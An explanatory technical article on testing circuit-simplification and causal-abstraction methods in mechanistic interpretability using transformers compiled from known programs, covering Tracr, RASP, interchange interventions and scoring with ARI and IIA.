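# Testing circuit simplification on transformers whose algorithm is known

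## What does it mean to simplify a circuit, and why test it on a known algorithm?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and alter a trained neural network's internal values to work out which algorithm it carries out. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers typically find the part of a network that produces one behaviour, called a circuit, then simplify it by merging its many pieces into a few groups and interpreting each group as one variable of an algorithm. It is hard to check that interpretation because the algorithm came from training and nobody wrote it down. One way to test the methods is to use them on networks whose algorithm the researchers chose in advance, and see whether they recover that algorithm.

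### Transformers and their circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a code for the token and changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

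Two kinds of component use that memory. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens it can attend to, takes information from each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, computing new information from what the stream holds there. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

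Components add to the stream instead of replacing it, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote. We can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever a later component can read an earlier one's output. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that carries out a given behaviour. For example, given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues with a two-digit number above 17. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents a search procedure that works backwards from the output and drops every edge whose removal has little effect. For this behaviour, the procedure kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

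Circuits are often much bigger than that. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a similar search on Pythia, a family of open language models, for the circuit behind a simple task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt. In the 410-million-parameter model, the search kept roughly 3,500 of 80,581 edges (4.3%).

Removing a component or edge means replacing its value, because the rest of the network still needs an input there. Researchers call this ablation. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average output over a dataset, and resampling uses its output on some other input. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and averages can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the choice of ablation may change which circuit the search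 returns.

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how well the remainder reproduces the full model's output. The result also depends on the details of the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues find that a circuit's accuracy can look up to 85 percentage points better if the test keeps all outgoing connections of each selected component, rather than only the connections the search picked.

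### Merging the parts

A list of 3,500 edges explains little. Researchers therefore simplify the circuit further by coarse-graining it, which means merging its parts into fewer groups and describing each group as one high-level variable or step.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) simplifies circuits by hand. Its graphs use finer nodes than heads and MLP layers, called features. These are the units of a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers, and they often respond to one recognisable concept. Even after pruning, the graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the team groups related features into "supernodes", each treated as one node. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital", each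 in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features influence the same later nodes, so merging them loses little that matters here. The team acknowledges that manual grouping is laborious and probably loses information.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good grouping puts the features for Dallas in one group, those for Texas in a second and those that promote the word "Austin" in a third. This shows a two-step lookup, from city to state and from state to capital. A bad grouping puts all of these features in a single group labeled "places in Texas". It hides the intermediate step, so nobody could use it to predict what happens if the Texas features alone are replaced with California ones, even though the label is accurate, the members plainly belong together, and ablating the group would still ruin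 the answer.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a system that automatically clusters features into supernodes. They say it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has, so they choose their own criteria: its members should play similar roles, it should not contain most of the circuit, and it should not mix features that push the output in opposite directions. These criteria seem sensible, but a grouping could meet all of them and still miss the steps of the model's algorithm, which would be hard to notice without already knowing the algorithm.

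Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe each feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and then sort the descriptions into groups called supernodes. On 97 of 100 questions of the Dallas type, the method produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

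Results on addition were much worse. Earlier studies had found that language models add along parallel paths, one for the exact final digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Across about 200 addition prompts, Patel and colleagues got 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic step. About two thirds named surface tokens such as a particular digit or the plus sign. The groups still scored well on a standard coherence test, which measures whether a group's members belong together but not whether the group is a step in the computation. Given a group's description and ten features, a judge model picked the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance.

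Even this negative result depends on the assumption that Gemma adds through parallel paths. The evidence for this account comes largely from Anthropic's work on its own models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma may well add in the same way, but the algorithm used as the test's reference came from another model.

### Swapping one value for another

A stricter approach treats a grouping as a hypothesis about what the network computes, derives a prediction from it, and intervenes to see if the prediction holds. The standard tool is the interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits, $x+y+z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S=x+y$, stores it at some location $L$ (a set of neurons, say), and then adds $z$. The test uses two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6):

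1. Run the network on the source input and save the values at $L$.
2. Run it on the base input, but overwrite the values at $L$ with the saved ones and let the rest of the computation proceed.
3. Make the matching change in the algorithm: run it on the base input with $S$ set to 4 + 5 = 9. It returns 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If the network also returns 12, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If $L$ held only $x$, the network would return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if $L$ held the finished total, it would return 15. Without intervention, all of these networks return 6 on the base input, so we can't use their ordinary behaviour to tell them apart.

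Write $N$ for the network, $C$ for the algorithm, $a$ for the base input and $a'$ for the source. The requirement is then

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a),$$

where the arrow means "takes the value it has on". If this holds for every pair of inputs, and likewise for the algorithm's other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: it correctly predicts how the network responds to interventions. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so one could check them all. For language researchers have to sample, and they report the share of sampled swaps on which the two outputs agree, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA.

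This is mechanically the same operation as resampling ablation, but the criterion for success is different. A faithfulness test succeeds if the output stays the same when everything outside the circuit changes, whereas a causal abstraction test succeeds if the output changes to the value the algorithm predicts. The second criterion is the one that matters for coarse-graining. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which an alignment divides the network's variables into one group for each variable of the algorithm and one group for the rest. The theory also covers values spread across many neurons, using an invertible change of coordinates (an alignment map).

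### Why passing the test does not settle it

More than one grouping can pass every interchange test, so passing doesn't prove that a grouping is the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several consistent interpretations of any given circuit. They also proposed two different algorithms for XOR and found that each fitted the network with a perfect IIA in more than one place.

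A researcher who finds one explanation of a large model that passes the tests will usually stop there, without knowing how many others would also pass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter if the goal is only to predict or steer the model. Differences between circuits can also be harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and found that circuits from the same model had different edges but were largely interchangeable in use, which suggests that they perform the same computation through redundant connections. But claiming that a particular variable is the one the model uses implies that the explanation is unique, and passing the tests isn't enough to show that.

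Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, observe that people can propose a candidate algorithm for two-digit addition because they have mastered the task themselves. People have no such algorithm to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

In a trained model, nobody can compare a grouping with the true variables, even if it looks coherent, preserves the behaviour and passes its interventions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that earlier work instead compared results with circuits that people had worked out by hand, which is laborious and possibly unreliable. Lindner and colleagues liken working without a known answer to developing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

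### Where known answers come from

The most direct way to know a transformer's algorithm is to write its weights instead of learning them. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights and assigns each variable a place in the model.

Another way is to train a network with gradient descent while penalising it whenever its output differs from a chosen algorithm's under interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) set out this idea, and Gupta and colleagues used a stricter version to make 86 transformers with known circuits. Training sets the weights, but the researchers decide which component does what.

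Researchers can also start from data that a known process generated, but this gives them weaker knowledge when they are studying a trained network. Geiger and colleagues used logical inference problems whose labels came from an algorithm that combines the relations between words step by step up a tree. That algorithm was only a hypothesis about how the trained networks produced the labels, so it still had to be tested. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hard test items right, and an older type of network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that only the BERT network had partly taken on the tree structure. Knowledge of the generating process is firmer ground for a test when the method's goal is to recover that process, as in the simulated causal systems on which Saulus and colleagues check their method, though those systems are not transformers.

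When a model's algorithm is known, researchers can check an interpretability method's results against it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests a way to detect whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They then made 100 model variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is almost no help in telling which program a model runs. Their measure, which compares internal representations, separated the programs. It was high for models that shared a program, and averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they could only compare their results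 with earlier researchers' conclusions about those models.

If a method recovers the variables when they are known, it is still unclear whether it would work on language models. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Failure is also hard to interpret. Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero and no two variables share a direction, so a method that suits ordinary trained networks might fail on a compiled one for reasons that have little to do with how well it works on ordinary ones.

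## How is a program compiled into transformer weights?

Compiling a program into a transformer requires a language made up of operations a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its designers wanted an abstract machine for reasoning about transformers, much as earlier researchers had used finite automata to reason about recurrent networks. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built the compiler Tracr on RASP.

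### Programming in RASP

A RASP program works on sequences that are as long as the input. It starts with `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). The programmer derives new sequences from these until one is the answer. Weiss and colleagues call each sequence an s-op, short for sequence operator, because strictly speaking it is a function that returns a sequence for any input. In a compiled model, the s-ops are the high-level variables, with one value per token.

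An elementwise operation computes the value at each position from other values at the same position. For example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] on the input "hello". An MLP layer does this kind of operation.

Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together do the work of an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition. It compares every key with every query and records the answers in a matrix called a selector, with one row per query position and one column per key position. On an input of three tokens, `select(indices, indices, <=)` picks out the keys that come no later than the query:

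$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

`aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With the values [10, 20, 30], the first row gives 10, the second (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and the third (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20. A row that selects nothing gives 0. RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts the selected positions in each row. `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))` counts how often each token occurs, so "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

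These restrictions limit programs to what a transformer can do. Programs move information between positions only through selectors. They have no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The running example of Lindner and colleagues is a three-line program called `frac_prevs`. For each position, it computes what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are "x":

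```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The original RASP compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs. To get a working network, Weiss and colleagues then trained one of that size, penalising it for wrong outputs and for attention patterns that differed from the program's. The trained network was 99.9% accurate on a counting task, and its attention patterns looked like the intended ones. This is good evidence that it learned the program, but that still has to be checked. Tracr removes the need for this check by computing the weights from the program instead of training them.

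### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens` feeds into `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed into the output.
2. It infers which values each node can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite, so every node has a finite set of values. With three tokens, for example, a fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr uses simple heuristics here, and the set sometimes includes values that never occur.
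3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after everything it depends on. This again uses heuristics, and the model may end up deeper than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace through the whole depth of the network.
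6. It assembles the weight matrices. Blocks that can run in parallel go into the same layer, and each head's weights are split into the query, key, value and output matrices that standard transformer code expects.

Before the last step, the model exists in an intermediate form called Craft, which DeepMind describes in Tracr's code repository as a small linear algebra library with named dimensions. Researchers can use these names to see what each dimension of the finished model means.

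### Turning values into vectors

Tracr writes a variable into the residual stream in one of two ways. A categorical encoding gives each possible value its own dimension, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot vector). A numerical encoding stores the value as a number in a single dimension.

The choice of encoding determines what the blocks can do. An MLP with a categorical input is a lookup table. If it has two categorical inputs, its first layer encodes every possible pair, so two variables with ten values each need 100 entries. An MLP with a numerical input sorts the number into buckets and returns a stored value for each. Attention heads can compare keys and queries only if they are categorical. The values a head averages must be numerical if it ever selects more than one token, because the average of several different one-hot vectors isn't the code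 for any value. `is_x` therefore has a numerical encoding.

The selector also has to become a pattern of attention weights. A head gives each pair of positions a score, and a function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Tracr sets the score $s_{ij}$ to 1 if position $i$ selects position $j$ and to 0 if not, and by default multiplies the scores by 100:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{100\,s_{im}}}$$

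If a row selects $k$ positions, each of them gets a weight of almost exactly $1/k$ and the others get almost 0, so the head computes the average that `aggregate` specifies.

This fails when a row selects nothing, because all its scores are then 0 and softmax spreads the attention evenly over the whole input. Tracr therefore requires a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in front of every input and gives it a score of 1/2. If the row selects any tokens, each of them gets $e^{50}$ times as much attention as BOS. If it selects none, BOS gets $e^{50}$ times as much attention as any other token, and so almost all of it. BOS thus serves as a default position outside the input. Lindner and colleagues note that trained transformers sometimes do something similar.

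Tracr also uses BOS to compute `selector_width`, the number $w$ of selected positions. It gives BOS a score of 1, so the head always attends to BOS along with the selected positions. BOS has a value of 1 and every other position has a value of 0, so the head outputs $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP computes $w$ from this. For an "l" in "hello", the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP returns 3 − 1 = 2. Lindner and colleagues' sorting program, `sort_unique`, uses such a count to find where each token belongs.

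Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the vector at each position before it enters a component. Layer normalisation would be awkward here because rescaling the vector would change the value of a numerical variable, which is stored as a magnitude.

### Running the compiled model

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode the token, its position and a constant 1 that components use as a bias. The other two, for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero.

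The program needs one MLP layer followed by one attention head. Tracr's models always begin with an attention layer and alternate from there, so this one has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. On the input "xacx", preceded by BOS, the first attention layer leaves the residual stream as it was. The first MLP layer then reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer compares positions, averages `is_x` over everything up to the current token, and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension:

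| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second MLP layer changes nothing, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

### What the labels give an evaluator

For a compiled model, the evaluator knows which dimensions hold each variable, which component writes it, and what value it should have on any input. A circuit-finding method is wrong if it includes the first attention layer of `frac_prevs`. If a grouping method reports a match for `is_x`, the evaluator can compare it with the dimension that actually holds `is_x`.

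The labels also make it easy to set up interchange interventions. For example, let the base input be "xacx" and the source input be "aaxa". If we copy the source's value of `is_x` at the third position into the base run, the variable becomes [1, 0, 1, 1], and both the program and the network return 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. If we instead copy the third position's token dimensions after the first MLP layer has run, the output stays the same because no later component reads them. These dimensions also show whether the token is an "x", so someone who only checked where the information is present would find it in both places.

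*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr's labels to compare two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, while the other first computes whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The two programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters. The labels identify a pair of features at each component under study, so the evaluation can strengthen or weaken each feature separately and measure the model's response.

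The labels don't cover every intermediate value in the network. The counting block, for example, produces $1/(1+w)$, which is not in the RASP program. A method that found this quantity would be right about the network, but an evaluator who checked only the program's named variables would count the finding as an error.

### What Tracr cannot express

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, including checking balanced brackets, though they had to rewrite a few. A more serious limitation is that these tasks differ from language modelling. Circuits in language models often make some next tokens slightly more likely and others less likely. RASP programs can't express this kind of computation because they output definite values. Their attention also either selects a token or ignores it, whereas a trained head can give one token slightly more weight than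 another.

Tracr also rejects selectors that combine several conditions, which RASP allows. Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting a list with repeated numbers uses one to select, for each token, the tokens that are smaller, or equal and earlier. Lindner and colleagues avoid it by adding to each number a small multiple of its position, so that no two are equal.

Adding the scores of two selectors generally fails to implement "or". The sum is 2 where both conditions hold, 1 where only one does and 0 where neither does. After multiplication by 100, softmax puts nearly all the weight on positions that score 2 and almost none on those that score 1, although both should count equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the variables are in separate orthogonal subspaces, no attention matrix can implement "or" except for very restricted conditions.

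A programmer can get around the problem by combining each pair of variables into a new one and selecting on that. This makes the residual stream much larger, because the numbers of possible values multiply. It also requires extra MLP blocks, so a selector in the program no longer corresponds to exactly one attention head. This is a real drawback when testing interpretability methods, since that simple correspondence is much of the reason for using a compiled model.

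### Getting enough programs

A benchmark needs many models, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to write a program for each of 121 simple algorithms. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest themselves. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, though a few use up to 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

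They then used 20 of the programs as examples in a prompt and the other 101 as a test. With five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of them (56%), and Claude 3 Opus solved 46%. When asked to write the same algorithms in Python, GPT-4 Turbo solved 96%, so its main difficulty was with RASP, not the algorithms. It mostly solved easy programs. Weighted by the number of RASP functions, its score was 0.29 out of 1.

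These were early 2024 models, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better, so I would not use the 56% as an estimate of what language models can do now.

The checking procedure is still useful whichever model writes the programs. A program had to run without errors, match a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's built-in validator and compile. The compiled transformer then had to agree with the program on the same 1,000 inputs. The validator is needed because Tracr does not convert every valid RASP program into equivalent weights. If a compiled model differs from its program, the ground truth is wrong, and an interpretability method would get a lower score for describing the network correctly.

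In some recent work, language models write the weights directly, with no intermediate language or compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models get the description and source code of a game, decide what each hidden unit should compute, and set the weights to match. One resulting network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) applies a related approach to transformers. This could produce a much wider range of test models than RASP can. But the description of the algorithm then comes from the language model's design notes, and researchers would have to check it against the weights before treating it as ground truth.

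### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses two of Tracr's limits. The first is the lack of loops. ALTA compiles a program into a transformer whose layers all share the same weights, so running more layers repeats the same step. The paper's simplest example computes parity, meaning whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones. Every position has a parity bit and a flag for whether it has finished, and only the first position starts out finished. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit and then sets its flag. On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position finishes after one layer and the third after two, giving 1, 1, 0. The final 0 is the parity of the whole list.

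ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of input values, with rules for only the combinations that matter. Shaw and colleagues use this to solve SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The variables in their program have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, yet the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, the longest commands take up to 512 layers. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalisation and cannot express probability distributions over outputs.

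Shaw and colleagues also compared compiled programs with trained transformers. They trained transformers on parity with lists of up to 20 bits and tested them on longer ones. The trained networks failed when a list had more ones than any list in training. A one-layer program that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd fails in the same way if its lookup rules cover only the totals seen in training. The step-by-step program handles these lists correctly and needs only 7 rules, compared with 31 for the counting program. Failing on the same inputs doesn't prove that the trained networks count, but it shows that they didn't learn the step-by-step program, even though a transformer can run it.

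In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) find a similar difference in graph neural networks rather than transformers. They compiled standard graph algorithms into the weights and compared these networks with trained ones. Breadth-first search, which can explore many nodes in parallel, was easier to learn than depth-first search, which probably has to go one step at a time.

Other compilers are designed to produce models closer to current language models. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) introduces PSL, a language for decoder transformers, the type that generates text. In *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, Rousell presents TLang, which supports rotary position encoding, a common way for language models to represent the distance between tokens. TLang also lets the programmer place features in superposition.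 Rousell suggests using models compiled from TLang to test circuit-finding methods.

One of Rousell's examples is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit should predict "Mary". Its first head marks repeated words by attending to earlier copies of the current token, but the current token also matches itself, so every word would look like a repeat. To fix this, Rousell has the head attend to BOS as strongly as to each matching token, and write +3 for every token it attends to and a further −6 for BOS. A word with no earlier copy splits its attention between itself and BOS, which gives 3 − 6/2 = 0. With one earlier copy, the attention splits three ways and gives 3 − 6/3 = 1. The compiled circuit does not work without this correction, which the usual verbal description leaves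 out.

Researchers have also started putting compiled algorithms inside pretrained language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) uses training to distil the internal values of a Tracr model into a pretrained one, partly so that circuit researchers have a known answer to check against in such a model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) uses no training and writes arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of two open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

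Sah has to handle normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. In the Granite and Qwen models that Sah modifies, normalisation multiplies the whole vector at a position by a factor $\lambda$, which the circuit has no direct access to and which can vary more than 250-fold. The circuit therefore stores a fixed reference value $r_0$ next to each number $x$. Normalisation turns these into $\lambda r_0$ and $\lambda x$, so their ratio is still $x/r_0$. An MLP layer can't divide one number by another directly, so Sah approximates the division with a sum over many units tuned to different scales. On 1,200 six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, the modified Granite model got 99.17% right and the modified Qwen model got 100%. When the same models were instead fine-tuned on 12,800 examples, they got 42.2% and 61.7%.

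Sah built these circuits to make arithmetic reliable, but they could also serve as known targets inside a real language model. They would probably be easier to find than learned circuits, because Sah adds new dimensions to the residual stream for them and keeps those dimensions separate from the model's original ones.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, describe an even larger example called Qwenputer, a complete 32-bit processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. Their own system compiles a small trained story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They restrict the generator to integer arithmetic and on/off neurons, so that the larger model can reproduce it exactly. A neuron that switches on when an integer $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, for example, becomes two ordinary MLP units:

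$$[z \ge \theta] = \max(0,\, z-\theta+1) - \max(0,\, z-\theta)$$

In the tested runs, the compiled generator produced the same characters as the standalone version. Chawla and Dhiman therefore know what every compiled unit computes and where it is. But the generator learned its weights from stories, so even after compilation nobody knows which higher-level variables those units make up.

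## What would count as recovering the program's variables?

A compiled transformer's algorithm is known, but an evaluator still has to decide how to compare a method's results with it. Some methods return groups of components, some a list of edges, and others values for proposed variables. Each kind of result has its own score, and scores for the same answer can conflict, even on a model with only four components.

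### A sorting program and its correct grouping

Lindner and colleagues' program `sort_unique` sorts a list of numbers that has no repeats. In condensed form, it has two lines:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For each token, the first line selects all the tokens below it and counts them to find out where the token belongs. The second line matches these target positions with the actual positions and moves each token to its place.

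The program printed in the Tracr paper has `<=` in the first line, so each token also counts itself and the target positions start at 1. DeepMind's code uses `<`, which matches RASP's numbering of positions from 0. Numbering from 1 is easier to read, so here `target_pos` is one more than the number of smaller tokens. For the input 3 1 2, `target_pos` is [3, 1, 2], so the 3 goes to position 3, the 1 to position 1 and the 2 to position 2, which gives 1 2 3.

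The compiled model alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers. The first attention layer (Attn 1) and the first MLP layer (MLP 1) together compute `target_pos`. The second attention layer (Attn 2) moves the tokens. The second MLP layer (MLP 2) does nothing, like the idle layers in `frac_prevs`. The correct grouping is therefore {Attn 1, MLP 1}, {Attn 2}, {MLP 2}.

### Scoring the groups

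The usual way to compare two groupings of the same items is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985. It is based on the number of pairs of items that both groupings put together, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. *Comparing high dimensional partitions, with the Coclustering Adjusted Rand Index* (2017) gives its general form as the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the maximum agreement minus the expected agreement.

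Let $t$ be the total number of pairs, $r$ the number that the correct grouping puts together, $c$ the number that the candidate puts together, and $b$ the number that both put together. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{b-\frac{rc}{t}}{\frac{r+c}{2}-\frac{rc}{t}}.$$

Four components make $t=6$ pairs, and the correct grouping joins only one of them, Attn 1 with MLP 1, so $r=1$.

Suppose one method returns {Attn 1, MLP 1}, {Attn 2, MLP 2}. It joins two pairs, one of them correctly, so $c=2$ and $b=1$:

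$$\frac{1-\frac{2}{6}}{\frac{3}{2}-\frac{2}{6}}=\frac{2/3}{7/6}\approx 0.57.$$

A second method sorts the components by type and returns {Attn 1, Attn 2}, {MLP 1, MLP 2}. It also joins two pairs, but neither is correct, so $b=0$:

$$\frac{0-\frac{2}{6}}{\frac{3}{2}-\frac{2}{6}}=\frac{-1/3}{7/6}\approx -0.29.$$

A score of 1 means that the groupings are identical, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative score is worse than chance. Chance here means shuffling the items at random among groups whose number and sizes stay fixed, as *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains. There are three ways to split four components into two pairs. One scores 0.57 and the other two score −0.29, so the average is exactly 0. A method that always guesses two pairs at random therefore gets 0.57 a third of the time, so one good score on a model this small is weak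 evidence.

The index has a more serious problem, which shows up when we score some other groupings:

| Candidate grouping | Pairs joined | Joined correctly | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Attn 1, MLP 1}, {Attn 2, MLP 2} | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| {Attn 1, MLP 1, MLP 2}, {Attn 2} | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| {Attn 1, MLP 1, Attn 2}, {MLP 2} | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every component by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four in one group | 6 | 1 | 0 |
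| {Attn 1, Attn 2}, {MLP 1, MLP 2} | 2 | 0 | −0.29 |

The ARI counts pairs of components without regard to what any of them does, so the second and third rows get the same score even though their mistakes are very different. The second row adds an idle layer to the group for `target_pos`, which doesn't change what the group computes. The third merges finding the target position with moving the token, and so loses the program's only intermediate variable.

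An evaluator can fix part of this by dropping components that ablation shows to be idle. Without MLP 2, the first candidate matches the correct grouping exactly, and its score rises from 0.57 to 1. The score of the candidate that groups components by type falls from −0.29 to −0.5.

### Scoring the response to interventions

Interchange interventions test what a group does. For example, if the base input is 3 1 2 and the source input is 1 3 2, the source's `target_pos` is [1, 3, 2]. If we replace the base's `target_pos` with this value while the program runs on the base, the 3 goes to position 1, the 1 to position 3 and the 2 to position 2. The program then returns 3 2 1 instead of 1 2 3.

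To run the same test on the network, we save the outputs of Attn 1 and MLP 1 on the source and write them over those layers' outputs on the base. Attn 2 still reads the base's tokens, 3 1 2, but now uses the source's target positions, so the network returns 3 2 1, the same output as the program.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a formula for the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such tests on which the two agree. In the notation used earlier for the network $N$ and the algorithm $C$, with $V$ as the variable under test, $L$ as its supposed location and $D$ as the set of base and source pairs, it is

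$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,a')\in D}\mathbf{1}\!\left[N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a)=C^{V\leftarrow a'}(a)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if not.

The score depends heavily on which inputs go into $D$. The pair above is actually a poor test, because some wrong locations would pass it. Suppose the location held the tokens that Attn 2 moves. The network would then send the source's tokens, 1 3 2, to the base's target positions, [3, 1, 2], and the result would also be 3 2 1. A source of 4 6 5 has the same target positions as 1 3 2 but different numbers, and it separates all the cases:

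| What the swapped location holds | Output with source 1 3 2 | Output with source 4 6 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `target_pos` | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 |
| The tokens that Attn 2 moves | 3 2 1 | 6 5 4 |
| The finished, sorted list | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 |
| Nothing the model uses | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |

Even a location that does nothing gets an IIA above zero. If the source happens to have the same order as the base, its `target_pos` is also the same, so the program predicts no change and the location passes the test. Three numbers have six possible orders, so with random inputs this gives an IIA of about 17%. If the evaluator scores each position separately, the IIA is 33%, because on average one position in three is correct by chance.

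### Why a grouping can fail one test and pass the other

The candidate {Attn 1, MLP 1}, {Attn 2, MLP 2} passes every intervention test, for any choice of inputs, even though its ARI is only 0.57. The first group is correct, so swapping it gives the predicted result. The second group should hold the sorted list. If we swap both of its layers using the source 4 6 5, the network returns 4 5 6, as the program predicts. Including MLP 2 in this group makes no difference because MLP 2 writes nothing on either input.

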